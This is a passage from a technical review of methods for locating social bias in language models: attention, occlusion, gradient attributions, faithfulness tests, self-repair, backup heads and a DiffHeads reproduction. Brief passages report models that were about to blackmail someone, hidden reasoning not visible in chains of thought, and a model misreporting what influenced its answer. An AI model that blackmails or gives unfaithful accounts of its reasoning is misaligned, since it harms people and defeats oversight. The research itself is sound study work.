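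They found a similar pattern with CVs. Qwen3-8B judged candidates for an IT job in eight prompts on which its answers varied, writing 500 chains of thought for each CV and type of name. The researchers replaced names and pronouns in the reasoning with neutral words and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, made a "no" more likely. On average, the presence or absence of these groups accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs.

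The 77.5% comes from a regression, not an intervention. If some of the groups consisted of sentences that announce the decision, such as "Therefore, the answer is no", they would account for the difference statistically without explaining what caused it. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) supports the general conclusion that reasoning can carry part of an attribute's effect without mentioning the attribute. It used causal mediation analysis and found that chains of thought written with a hint in the prompt changed the final answer even when they never mentioned the hint.

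A model's written reasoning may not show all of the reasoning behind its answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied filler, such as counting or random numbers, that helps a model solve unrelated problems. The researchers blocked attention between different parts of the text while Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, and found that the benefit didn't depend on any single attention path. In another test, blocking the filler tokens from attending to one another lowered accuracy more than blocking them from attending to the final question. The tokens seem to use one another's results, which a reader can't see. Similarly, the vectors for a harmless sentence about "six years of experience" could hold information about religion.

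### Swapping the prompt and the reasoning separately

Swapping the term and regenerating both the reasoning and the answer still measures the term's whole effect on the decision, whatever the reasoning contains. Both prompts need the same reasoning setting, because *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that reasoning can itself remove or create a gap. A researcher can then combine each prompt with the reasoning the model wrote for the other. The table shows invented results for the accountant, averaged over many chains of thought.

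| Chance of "yes" | Reasoning written for the Christian applicant | Reasoning written for the Muslim applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says "Christian" | 80% | 67% |
| Prompt says "Muslim" | 78% | 64% |

The total gap is 16 points. Swapping only the reasoning changes the result by 13 or 14 points, and swapping only the prompt changes it by 2 or 3. Most of the effect therefore passes through the model's written reasoning, and the next step is to find which sentences differ between the two columns. If the rows had differed more than the columns, suppressing the decision's attention to the term in the prompt would make more sense.

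Before exchanging the reasoning, the researcher has to change any mention of religion in it to match the new prompt. Otherwise the prompt might describe a Christian applicant and the reasoning a Muslim one. The model also recomputes the vectors for the transplanted text, which loses the information the old vectors held about the original term beyond what the words express. In the results, that part of the effect is counted as coming from the prompt.

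Transplanted text can also have too little effect. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage models that were about to blackmail someone by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other chains of thought, had almost no effect on average. Sentences that the model had generated at that point changed its behaviour far more, in some cases preventing the blackmail. If the model would hardly ever write "Weekend work may be a difficulty" about a Christian applicant, it may ignore or contradict the inserted sentence, which would make the difference between the columns too small.

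## Testing the probes against measured unfairness

A probe gives a social attribute term a number, such as its attention weight or the effect of hiding it. If the probe can find unfair treatment, this number should be higher in texts where swapping the group changes the output more. Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 variants of explanation methods on models that detect toxic comments.

### How the comparison works

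The comments come from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and each names a racial, gender or religious group. For every comment, the researchers used each method to score the social attribute term, then measured the individual unfairness of the prediction by swapping that term for another. They then calculated the correlation between the scores and the measured unfairness.

They did this separately for each combination of group and predicted class, such as comments about Black people that the model called toxic, and averaged the absolute values. Pooling all the comments could mislead, because if a model treated comments about Black people worse in general and a probe always scored "black" higher than "white", the probe's scores would correlate with unfairness even if it couldn't tell which of the predictions about Black people were unfair. One drawback of using absolute values is that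 a method that gave its lowest scores to the most unfair predictions would also count as a success.

Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained on the comments. The other three, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are instruction-following models that were given a prompt asking whether the comment was toxic. Wang and colleagues left out chain-of-thought reasoning because, when it was included, the explanation methods attributed most of the prediction to the reasoning and little to the comment.

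Several methods use gradients. The gradient for a token is a vector, commonly reduced to one number by taking either the average of its entries, which can be positive or negative, or its length (the L2 norm), which is never negative. "Input × gradient" first multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, and integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The table shows the correlations for race on Civil Comments.

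| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, average | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
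| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Plain attention weights did as well as occlusion in BERT but were nearly useless in Qwen, where rollout and flow did even worse. The causal mask may be part of the reason, because it concentrates attention at the start of the prompt, where Qwen's instructions are. Even the best methods were much weaker for Qwen. A correlation of 0.62 means that the score accounts for about 38% of the variation in unfairness, and a correlation of 0.32 means that it accounts for about 10%.

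Occlusion and the gradient lengths again did well for gender and religion, and for the other models. The best methods' correlations were mostly statistically significant in all, or all but one, of the combinations of group and class. Correlations were low mainly in models that treated the groups almost equally. Shortening the probes' list of terms to "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her" hardly changed the results, even though the swaps still used 222 words for each gender.

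The signed averages did badly partly because individual unfairness has no sign. Suppose "black" raises the probability of "toxic" by 10 points in one comment and lowers it by 10 in another. The unfairness may be the same in both, but a signed score would be positive in the first and negative in the second. But in BERT, signed occlusion did nearly as well as its absolute value, so the effect must usually have had the same sign within one group and class. The averaged gradients probably got that sign wrong, which is also how Wang and colleagues explain the gradients' poor results.

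The 16 variants don't include AtMan or any other form of attention suppression, so the study gives no direct evidence about these methods. A full knockout should do about as well as occlusion, because both remove the term.

### Why occlusion has a head start

Occlusion changes the text and compares outputs, and so does the swap that serves as the standard. How close are the two? Let o(x) be the occlusion score, the probability of the predicted class for the original text minus its probability with the term hidden. Texts that differ only in the term become identical once it is hidden, so the hidden version cancels out of any difference between them, and

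IU(x) = | o(x) − average of o(x^(g′)) |

with the average running over the other groups. In the earlier example, a comment had a 70% probability of being toxic with "Muslims", 40% with "Christians" and 60% with "Jews". Suppose it has 45% with the word hidden. The occlusion scores are then 25, −5 and 15 points. The last two average 5, and 25 − 5 gives the individual unfairness of 20 points. Individual unfairness is therefore a difference between occlusion scores, and a correlation with one of those scores is partly built in. (The formula is exact only if occlusion hides all the social attribute terms together. Wang and colleagues hid tokens one at a time and kept the largest score.)

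The correlation can still fail when a model reacts strongly to every religion but treats them all alike, because occlusion scores are then high and individual unfairness is zero. The correlation can be weak in practice, as in Qwen, where it is 0.27. Attention weights and gradients lack occlusion's advantage because neither involves changing the text, so attention's correlation of 0.62 in BERT is more impressive than the same figure for occlusion.

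A gap in error rates between groups, measured on real comments, would be a more independent standard. Wang and colleagues tried to predict such gaps across models from the probes' scores and did no better than chance. But gaps measured on one set of comments also failed to predict the gaps on another, so they may have been too noisy for any method to predict.

### Picking the fairest model

A developer might want to compare models by how heavily each relies on social attribute terms. To test whether the probes could support this, Wang and colleagues ran them on seven versions of each encoder, six of them trained with a method for reducing bias, and on each instruction-following model with four prompts. They averaged the absolute scores of the terms over 200 to 500 validation texts and checked whether ranking the models by this average matched ranking them by individual unfairness on other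 texts.

None of the methods did this reliably. Some had high rank correlations for one type of bias but failed on another. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation texts worked better, and it ranked the four prompts perfectly. It often takes less compute too. On Qwen3-4B, occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment because it hid every token in turn, while measuring unfairness by swapping the group needs one extra run for each other group.

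Wang and colleagues suspect that the training methods changed the explanation scores as well as the models' behaviour. A probe's scores aren't on the same scale across models. If one version of BERT has larger gradients for all words, "black" will get a higher score in that version even if its predictions are fairer. Comparing two comments within the same model avoids this problem.

### Using a probe as a training signal

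The scores can also serve as a penalty during training, as Kennedy and colleagues had used occlusion. The quantity to minimise is

total loss = task loss + α × average score of the social attribute terms

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues tried several values and kept the model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation texts.

For all three types of bias, the penalty reduced the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments the models missed. With integrated gradients and BERT, for example, the gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell by 1 point. Other measures got worse. The gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen for equal false alarms. Attention and attention flow worked well as penalties on BERT. Across models, attention-based methods and the length of input × gradient were the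 most dependable choices.

Combining a penalty with group-swapped training comments worked better than either alone. A penalty on input × gradient reduced individual unfairness for race to 1.47 points, and adding the swapped comments reduced it to 0.001, so the model's predictions barely depended on which race a comment named.

### When training has lowered the score

A network can reduce a penalty on attention to "black" by no longer using the word, or by giving it less attention while still using it. If a head's attention weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the value it multiplies grows from 1 to 10, the contribution remains 0.5. The weight then no longer indicates how much the model uses the word. The same is true if the information reaches the answer through neighbouring positions.

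Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties to reduce racial bias. The correlations for attention-based methods dropped substantially, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. The correlations for occlusion and most of the gradient lengths barely fell, and some rose. Integrated gradients did worse when the penalty also used gradients.

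An occlusion test is harder to pass without real change in the model because it compares outputs, whatever route the information takes through the network. The formula for individual unfairness implies that if hiding the term never moves the probability by more than 1 percentage point for any group, swapping the groups cannot move it by more than 2. A small attention weight implies no such limit, so low attention to "she" is poor evidence of fairness in a model whose developers trained it to have low attention to that word.

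### Asking a language model, or a person

A simpler test is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mention race and asked both Qwen itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes had influenced each one. In a second version, the models listed the five words that had mattered most, and the researchers flagged the prediction if the list contained a racial term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the longest gradients for the racial term. A good test should flag predictions with high individual unfairness, shown here in percentage points.

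| Test | Predictions flagged | Unfairness of flagged predictions | Unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient length, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen flagged very few predictions, and those were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS did better but missed most of the unfairness. The half of the predictions chosen by gradient length contained 98% of the unfairness.

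Some of that success may have little to do with race. A small change in the log-odds moves the probability 25 times as much at 50% as it does at 99%. When a model is almost certain, both the gradient and the effect of a swap are therefore small, whichever word is tested, so the gradient test may partly be sorting comments by how sure Qwen was. Within each group and class, the correlation between the flag and unfairness was only 0.19. Scoring another word in each comment, or using log-odds throughout, would show how much of the result depends on the racial term.

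Newer models can also misreport what influenced them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a question in which Helen does badly in the mathematics part of an interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths. Its answer depended on both gender and the two people's qualifications, but it reported that both had zero importance.

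Human auditors are another possibility. In a small study by Wang and colleagues, six people looked at explanations for 48 predictions and rated how biased each prediction seemed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw the absolute occlusion scores, 0.40 with attention, and 0.12 with the length of input × gradient. Yet they rated attention the hardest of the three to interpret and input × gradient the easiest. With so few predictions, the difference between 0.43 and 0.40 isn't meaningful, but absolute occlusion and attention are probably better than input × gradient.

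Comparing a probe's output with the words that people highlight tests its plausibility. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes and asked crowd workers to mark the words that conveyed them. The words picked out using attention had a 38% overlap with those marked by at least two of three workers, and three other methods had overlaps of 32% to 38%. The methods rarely picked pronouns, but this may be weak evidence about BERT because the researchers discarded the scores for stopwords, very common words that include "he" and "she" in standard lists.

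### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual tests of faithfulness ask whether the words an explanation ranks highest really matter to the model. Let s(x) be the probability of the predicted class and R the set of top-ranked words. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce it. Researchers usually average each measure over several sizes of R, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

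Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a text is about a nurse, and the text contains both "she" and "her". One explanation highlights "she". Removing that word leaves the probability at 90% because "her" remains, and keeping only that word gives 88%. Another explanation highlights "ward". Removing that word lowers the probability to 60%, and keeping only that word gives 55%. Sufficiency favours the first explanation, because keeping only its highlighted word lowers the probability by 2 points rather than 35. Comprehensiveness favours the second, because removing its highlighted word lowers the probability by 30 points rather than 0. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that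 whoever runs the test has to justify the choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

### Faithful methods and useful ones

Wang and colleagues saw no clear link between how faithful a method is and how much unfairness it finds. The table shows some of their results for race in BERT, with the first two columns in percentage points. The DecompX method follows each token's contribution through the layers.

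| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | −2.8 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | −0.9 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.7 | −0.4 | 0.45 |
| Input × gradient, average | 7.4 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| Input × gradient, length | 4.9 | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| Attention weight | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

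DecompX was the most faithful on both measures, but attention was much better at detecting unfairness. (A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident when given only the selected words.) Absolute occlusion had almost the lowest comprehensiveness and the highest correlation. It ranks words that support the prediction together with words that count against it, so removing its top words can leave the probability almost unchanged.

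Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. The faithfulness tests score the ranking of all the words in a text, whereas detecting unfairness requires a good score only for the social attribute term. The tests also hide words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a test has to change the inputs and measure the output that the explanation is about. A test for unequal treatment of Muslims and Christians would therefore swap the words "Muslim" and "Christian".

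Occlusion also has an advantage in these tests, since it scores words by hiding them and comprehensiveness is measured by hiding words too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out a similar problem with a test of whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Some methods guarantee this by design, so they pass automatically.

### Keeping the same amount of text

The results also depend on how the words are removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that replacing words with mask tokens instead of deleting them worsened one method's comprehensiveness from 0.66 to 0.60 and its sufficiency from 0.26 to 0.38. The better methods beat random scores either way.

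Some researchers use softer versions of the tests, which treat each word's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word's vector with that probability, and the soft comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a scoring method can do better on soft sufficiency by keeping more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and attention only 17, so random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and attention got 0.052.

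Huang and Chan therefore raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same share π of the words:

average of s_i^α = π

If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. To keep only 30% of the words, α has to be about 2.7, which turns the scores into 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002 without changing their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 5% to 95% and combine the results. For tests that remove whole words, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler remedy, removing the same number of tokens for every method.

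Attention looks better with this correction. Huang and Chan tested the last layer's attention weights in three models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on five datasets each. Attention beat random scores in all 15 comparisons of sufficiency and in 11 of 15 comparisons of comprehensiveness. In the largest model, it had the best average sufficiency of the seven methods tested and the second-best average comprehensiveness, behind the researchers' own method, which combines attention with gradients. That method's lead may come partly from tuning, because the researchers chose how many layers it used with the same measure they then used to rank it.

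Another version of the test removed words but kept the attention weights from the original text, so only the words' content changed. Several gradient methods then did slightly better than attention on average. Evidently, some words that receive a lot of attention contribute little content, as the work on short value vectors suggests.

### Comparing with random words

A sufficiency of 0.06 may sound good, but random words might have done just as well. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a probability of 78%. Attention picks "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these two words alone give 72%. With an empty text the model says 50%, so the two words retain

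(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

or 79% of the effect. ICE then draws 50 random sets of two words from the sentence and calculates the same figure for each. If attention's choice beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A method that picks words blindly should have a win rate of about 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty ran this test on seven models. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the top 20% of tokens, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. Each cell shows attention's win rate in per cent, first with deletion and then with infilling.

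| Model | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
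| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention usually beat random words, but often not by much, and a good result for one model or task is weak evidence of a good result for another. Results differ most strikingly for Llama 3.2 on inference, where attention looks excellent with deletion but worse than chance with infilling. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both the deletion and infilling figures and trusting a result more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen on the same task.

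Across attention and gradients, 18 of the 56 win rates with deletion were below 50%, and only four of the 18 involve attention. Basu and Chakraborty call explanations with such rates anti-faithful. But half of the 18 are within 5 points of 50%, and the paper's margins of error for similar figures are about 4 or 5 points, so some of these results may be due to chance.

In the film example, the gradient wrongly selected "a" and "movie", and in other sentences it also wrongly selected a function word at the start. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found the same bias toward the start of the text in ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT. A sentence such as "She works on a ward" begins with its social attribute term, so a plain gradient might rank "She" highly even if the model's answer didn't depend on it.

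ICE also casts doubt on the faithfulness scores that Wang and colleagues calculated for Qwen by replacing words with padding tokens. When Basu and Chakraborty did this with GPT-2, attention's win rate fell from 60% to 13%, which they attributed to degenerate outputs. The mismatch between faithfulness and detecting unfairness is therefore better established for BERT, for which Wang and colleagues used mask tokens.

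ICE found that the words attention picked out in BERT did statistically significantly better than random words in 33% of full film reviews and in 0% of the texts in four other datasets. The zeros are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because with 100 random sets per text and a correction for about 500 tests, any rate below 10% should show up as zero. Even so, attention in BERT did poorly at picking out the words a prediction depends on, although it had done as well as occlusion at showing which predictions about race were unfair.

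## False findings and the controls that expose them

If a researcher removes an attention head and the model's advice to a Muslim and a Christian applicant still differs by the same amount, the head may have nothing to do with religion. But another head may do the same job, later layers may have compensated for the loss, or a bug may have left the head in place. A smaller gap is no easier to interpret, because removing the head may have made the model worse at answering in general.

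### Later layers that make up for a loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for other prompts. They compared how much the layer itself had added to the score of the model's top answer (the score that the final softmax turns into a probability) with how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output and let the rest of the network run. The fall would equal the layer's contribution if no later layer responded to the change, and exceed it if later layers relied on the missing information, but for most layers it was smaller.

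When a layer was removed, a later attention layer added more to the top answer's score, and late feedforward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer can therefore make it look much less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour when they removed single heads from several families of models reading ordinary text. They define

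self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. The amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the score. Finding no effect on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

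Some self-repair involves no other head. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the rest 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's contribution on average. Setting a head's output to zero changes the length most, so they recommend avoiding that method or holding the divisor at its original value.

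The log ratio of two answers is much less sensitive to this problem. It equals the difference between their output scores, so making every score 2% larger only changes a difference of 0.80 to 0.816. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured the difference between the scores of "true" and "false", which may be why it found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined.

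Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the idea that models have backups that switch on after a loss. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set the signal in these neurons to different strengths, λ. A strength of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line:

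contribution = a + γλ

With a = 1 and γ = −3, for example, the component contributes −2 to the correct verdict in a normal run and +1 once the signal is removed. The component was already opposing the key neurons in the normal run, and it stopped when their signal was removed. Of 81 later components, 52 behaved like this, 16 reinforced the signal and 13 had no reliable slope.

Zeroing a head or replacing its output with an average sets λ to a different value for every prompt, which makes the results hard to compare. With a minimal pair, a researcher can instead set the head's output to the midpoint of its outputs for "Muslim" and "Christian". The head then contributes the same to both prompts and keeps most of its other functions.

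### Heads and words that can replace one another

GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the name-copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the output score for "Mary" was 2.57 higher than for "John". Removing all three heads changed this difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

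To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. The score is the growth in the effect. An invented example shows why single tests fail:

| Heads removed | Gap between Muslim and Christian applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.76 |
| B | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.25 |

Removing B has no effect while A is present, but it lowers the gap by 0.51 once A is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head if a method scores heads one at a time in the intact model. This applies to gradients as well as to single removals.

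For GPT-2 small, the method ranked the known backup heads above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Among 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues found 16 that disturbed the model about as much as the three main heads. When the method started from these sets instead, it ranked the backups above other heads only 40% of the time, so it works only if the researcher already knows the main heads.

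Editing the text can similarly lead to false nulls. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted or replaced words in the prompts of five language models and found that they sometimes still answered correctly. In small transformers trained only on undamaged number sequences, switching off all eight heads in a single layer made little difference to this recovery. Garg and Beck didn't test social attribute terms, but a model may recover a masked "she" in the same way. A quick check is to give the model the masked text and ask it to guess the person's gender.

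### Damage that looks like a finding

Jahan zeroed 20 heads in DistilGPT-2, which more than doubled its perplexity, but didn't zero 20 random heads for comparison. It's therefore unclear how much the gap between "he" and "she" shrank because of general damage to the model.

Removing random heads can even hurt a model more than removing the selected ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a cell instead of text. The task was to predict which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes. Removing the top 50 lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered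 it to 0.697, which was significant. Both drops are small, but if the ranking had identified the most important heads, removing the top 50 should have lowered the score more. Kendiukhov also confirmed that the removals had changed the model's internal vectors, which rules out a bug as the cause of the null result.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, slightly reduced a measure of gender bias by altering four attention heads, an effect that altering random heads did not reproduce. The model assigned one of 42 occupations to each of 25,416 photographs of people, and labelled 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male doctors. They replaced the outputs of four of the model's 384 heads with their averages and measured Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to gender and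 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible. V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. When they did the same with ten random sets of four heads from the same layers, V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The same procedure for age lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222.

Yasser and colleagues chose which heads to remove by trying 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and keeping the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy. The random sets were not selected this way, so the comparison favoured the chosen heads. Still, the fall in V was more than nine times the standard deviation of the random results, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it. Removing the heads did not make the model neutral. The share of female doctors it recognised rose from 13% to 30%, but its accuracy on nurses fell by 5 points.

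### An attempt to reproduce DiffHeads

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, S. M. Seefat Alam applied controls of this kind to DiffHeads, which masks heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. Alam used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models in which Han and colleagues had masked heads. Alam used role-play prompts to ask the models to choose between two groups, and again counted an answer as unfair if the model chose one and fair if it declined or hedged.

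As in the original study, direct prompts produced far more unfair answers than step-by-step prompts did (80% against 22.5% for Qwen, and 78% against 17% for Llama). But the heads with the highest scores for unfair answers were not concentrated in late layers, where Han and colleagues had reported finding them. In seven of the eight versions of the analysis, they tended to be in earlier layers than chance would predict.

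To see what else the scores might reflect, Alam sorted the same answers by length instead of fairness and scored every head again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored highly for unfair answers also tended to score highly for short ones. This seemed plausible, because naming a group takes fewer words than explaining why one won't choose. Four further checks supported this, and DiffHeads seemed only to have found heads that respond to short answers.

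All of this evidence was correlational, and most of the short answers were also unfair. Alam therefore asked the same 60 questions with two more prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence, to get long unfair answers and short fair ones. The ten selected heads in Qwen stayed the same. The table shows how their score correlated with length and with unfairness under each prompt.

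| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step by step | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

If the heads responded to length, the correlation in the middle column would be clearly negative for every prompt, but it is near zero for one and positive for another. With the one-sentence prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. That alone is weak evidence, because those answers averaged ten tokens and their length could hardly vary. Comparing the prompts also counts against length, because those that gave answers of about 10 and 384 tokens raised the score, while the one that gave answers of about 165 tokens lowered it.

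The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation, more than length and unfairness together (52%). The four prompts differed in wording, instruction position and answer format, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

The scores in the last column could reflect a response to group words rather than to unfairness. Under Alam's labelling rule, an answer could count as unfair only if it named a group. The fair answers to the one-sentence prompt almost never did, since the model wrote phrases such as "not determined by gender". The label matched the presence of a group word in 59 of 60 answers, a correlation of 0.95. A head that responds to the word "men" would therefore get nearly the same score as a head that responds to unfairness, and further analysis of the same answers can't distinguish the two.

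### What happened when Alam masked the heads

DiffHeads compares each head's output with a reference vector, but the original paper doesn't specify which layer the vector comes from. Alam tried the head's own layer and the final layer. These choices led to largely different sets of selected heads, and Alam tested each set on 80 new questions. The percentages in the table exclude answers that the labelling rule couldn't classify.

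| Model and source of the reference vector | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable answers after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen, own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama, own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Only the last row shows less unfairness. Alam excluded it because 25 of its 80 answers were unclassifiable, more than the 20% limit applied throughout, and attributed the improvement to broken output. This exclusion removed the only result in DiffHeads' favour. A separate screen for garbled text flagged just one of the 80 answers, so some of the 25 may have been readable answers that the classification rule couldn't handle.

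For comparison, Alam masked ten random sets of heads in each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Without the sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers, unfairness ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama, so a test of only one random set could have given a result anywhere in those ranges. Han and colleagues reduced unfair direct answers by 29 points in Llama and 21 points in Qwen. Random variation would not explain reductions that large, because the largest fall from any of these random sets was about 12 points.

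A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have detected an effect. As a positive control, Alam masked the opposite selection of heads, those that score highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 fair answers into unfair ones in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no answer changed in the other direction (p = 0.000027 for the two models together). The code, questions and labels could therefore detect a change. The result doesn't show that these heads have a special role, because masking three of the random sets in Qwen turned between 12 and 19 fair answers into unfair ones.

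### Broken answers and masks that were never on

How a researcher counts unclassifiable answers can change the result. On an earlier set of 100 questions, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers. With one random set of heads masked, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that were unclassifiable. Excluding those 18, the unfair rate is 97.6%, almost unchanged from 98%. Counting them as "not unfair" lowers the rate to 80%, which looks like successful debiasing. The screen flagged 34 answers in the masked run as garbled, with phrases such as "People from the the north".

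Alam points to a more extreme case in the tables of *Attention Pruning*. In one comparison, randomly removing heads gave the best bias score but raised perplexity about a millionfold, and a model that writes nonsense expresses few stereotypes.

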